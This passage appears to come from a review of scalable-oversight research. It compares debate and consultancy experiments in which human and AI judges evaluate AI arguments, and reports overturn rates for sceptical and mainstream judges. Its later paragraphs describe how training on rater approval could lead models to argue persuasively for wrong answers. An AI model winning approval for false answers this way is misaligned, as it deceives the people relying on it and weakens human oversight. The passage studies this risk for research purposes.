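People who doubt the scientific consensus did better at rejecting false claims from an AI. They may be more suspicious of any confident adviser, which helps when half the advice is wrong. If the assistant were right 90 percent of the time, the same overturn rates would make mainstream judges about 80 percent accurate and sceptics about 78 percent. Each group had only 34 people, and the difference in accuracy was not significant in a statistical model that allowed for repeated answers by the same person (p = 0.11).

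With debate, accuracy was similar for mainstream judges (71 percent) and sceptics (69 percent). Hearing the other side especially helped mainstream judges keep right answers. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 9 percent of debates, compared with 23 percent of consultancies.

Carro and colleagues measured a different kind of prior belief. Before the specific question, they asked judges a general one, such as whether reliable supersonic aircraft had ever existed. Among judges who got the general question wrong, 34 percent chose the true specific statement after consultancy and 44 percent after debate. Among the other judges, 58 percent did so after consultancy and 70 percent after debate. Debate seems to have helped the mistaken group most, raising their accuracy from 20 to 44 percent, but the gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Even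 after hearing both sides, most of that group still chose a false statement that fit their mistaken general belief.

### Does assigning wrong answers exaggerate the danger?

No developer would knowingly use an assistant that is wrong half the time. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) designed the comparison in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* so that consultancy would not suffer from what they call "forced false advocacy". Their judges were AI models, so their results don't measure how often people overturn verdicts, but the criticism of forced false advocacy applies equally to experiments with people.

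Judges' accuracy in consultancy depends on how often the consultant is right, so it is a poor forecast of how they would do with a consultant that is right more or less often. If Rahman and colleagues' judges kept the same overturn rates, they would do better with a consultant than alone as long as it was right more than about 52 percent of the time. With one that was right 90 percent of the time, they would score about 79 percent, compared with 62 percent alone and 90 percent if they copied its answers. In practice, they would probably trust such a consultant more and so overturn fewer of its wrong verdicts.

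The criticism is less convincing as an explanation of why people accept wrong arguments. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study, the assistant was meant to give correct verdicts, yet raters who saw its reasoning and judgments overturned only about 45 percent of its wrong verdicts, along with 14 percent of its right ones. The figures for COVID-19 claims were similar, at 37 and 16 percent. Where the AI was wrong, people working without it were also almost equally accurate in the two cases, at about 61 percent. The raters and tasks differed, so the match may be partly luck, but accidental errors evidently mislead people too.

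Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, found the same problem with models that weren't assigned wrong answers to argue for. They compared language models with search engines as aids for 80 online workers checking claims. The models judged each claim and explained why, and people relied too much on explanations that were wrong. Si and colleagues conclude that the models' explanations may not reliably replace reading the passages that a search engine retrieves, especially when a mistake could do serious harm. Jain and colleagues similarly found that search results and quotations helped raters without causing over-reliance.

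Experiments that assign a model to argue for a wrong answer can understate the danger. Michael and colleagues think GPT-4 may have argued badly for wrong answers partly because its training had encouraged honesty. Judges could use the weak arguments as a clue that the answer was wrong. When a model makes an honest mistake, it may argue for the wrong answer as fluently as it would for the right one, which leaves judges without that clue.

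Future assistants may also learn to persuade, because reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards answers that raters approve, whether or not they are true. In the story experiments, judges accepted 13 percent of GPT-4's wrong verdicts and 40 percent of wrong verdicts from skilled human debaters. This suggests that a model that learned to argue like the debaters could win approval for about three times as many of its wrong answers. Right answers would still be rewarded more often, since judges accepted about 88 percent of the debaters' right verdicts. The incentive to argue for a wrong answer is greatest on questions where the model can't find the right one.

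Khan and colleagues tested a mild form of this pressure by generating more versions of each argument and keeping the most persuasive. This helped consultants arguing for wrong answers more than those arguing for right ones, and the judge became less accurate. In debates, more persuasive models made the judge more accurate. The judge was another language model, so the tests do not measure how often people overturn AI verdicts.

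The experiments with human judges show that people often accept a well-argued wrong answer. Because none of the experiments trained a consultant on those judges' approval, they don't show how quickly such training would make these answers more common or more convincing. Researchers could measure this by having new raters review the mistakes a model makes on its own before and after training on raters' approval, then comparing how many they overturn.
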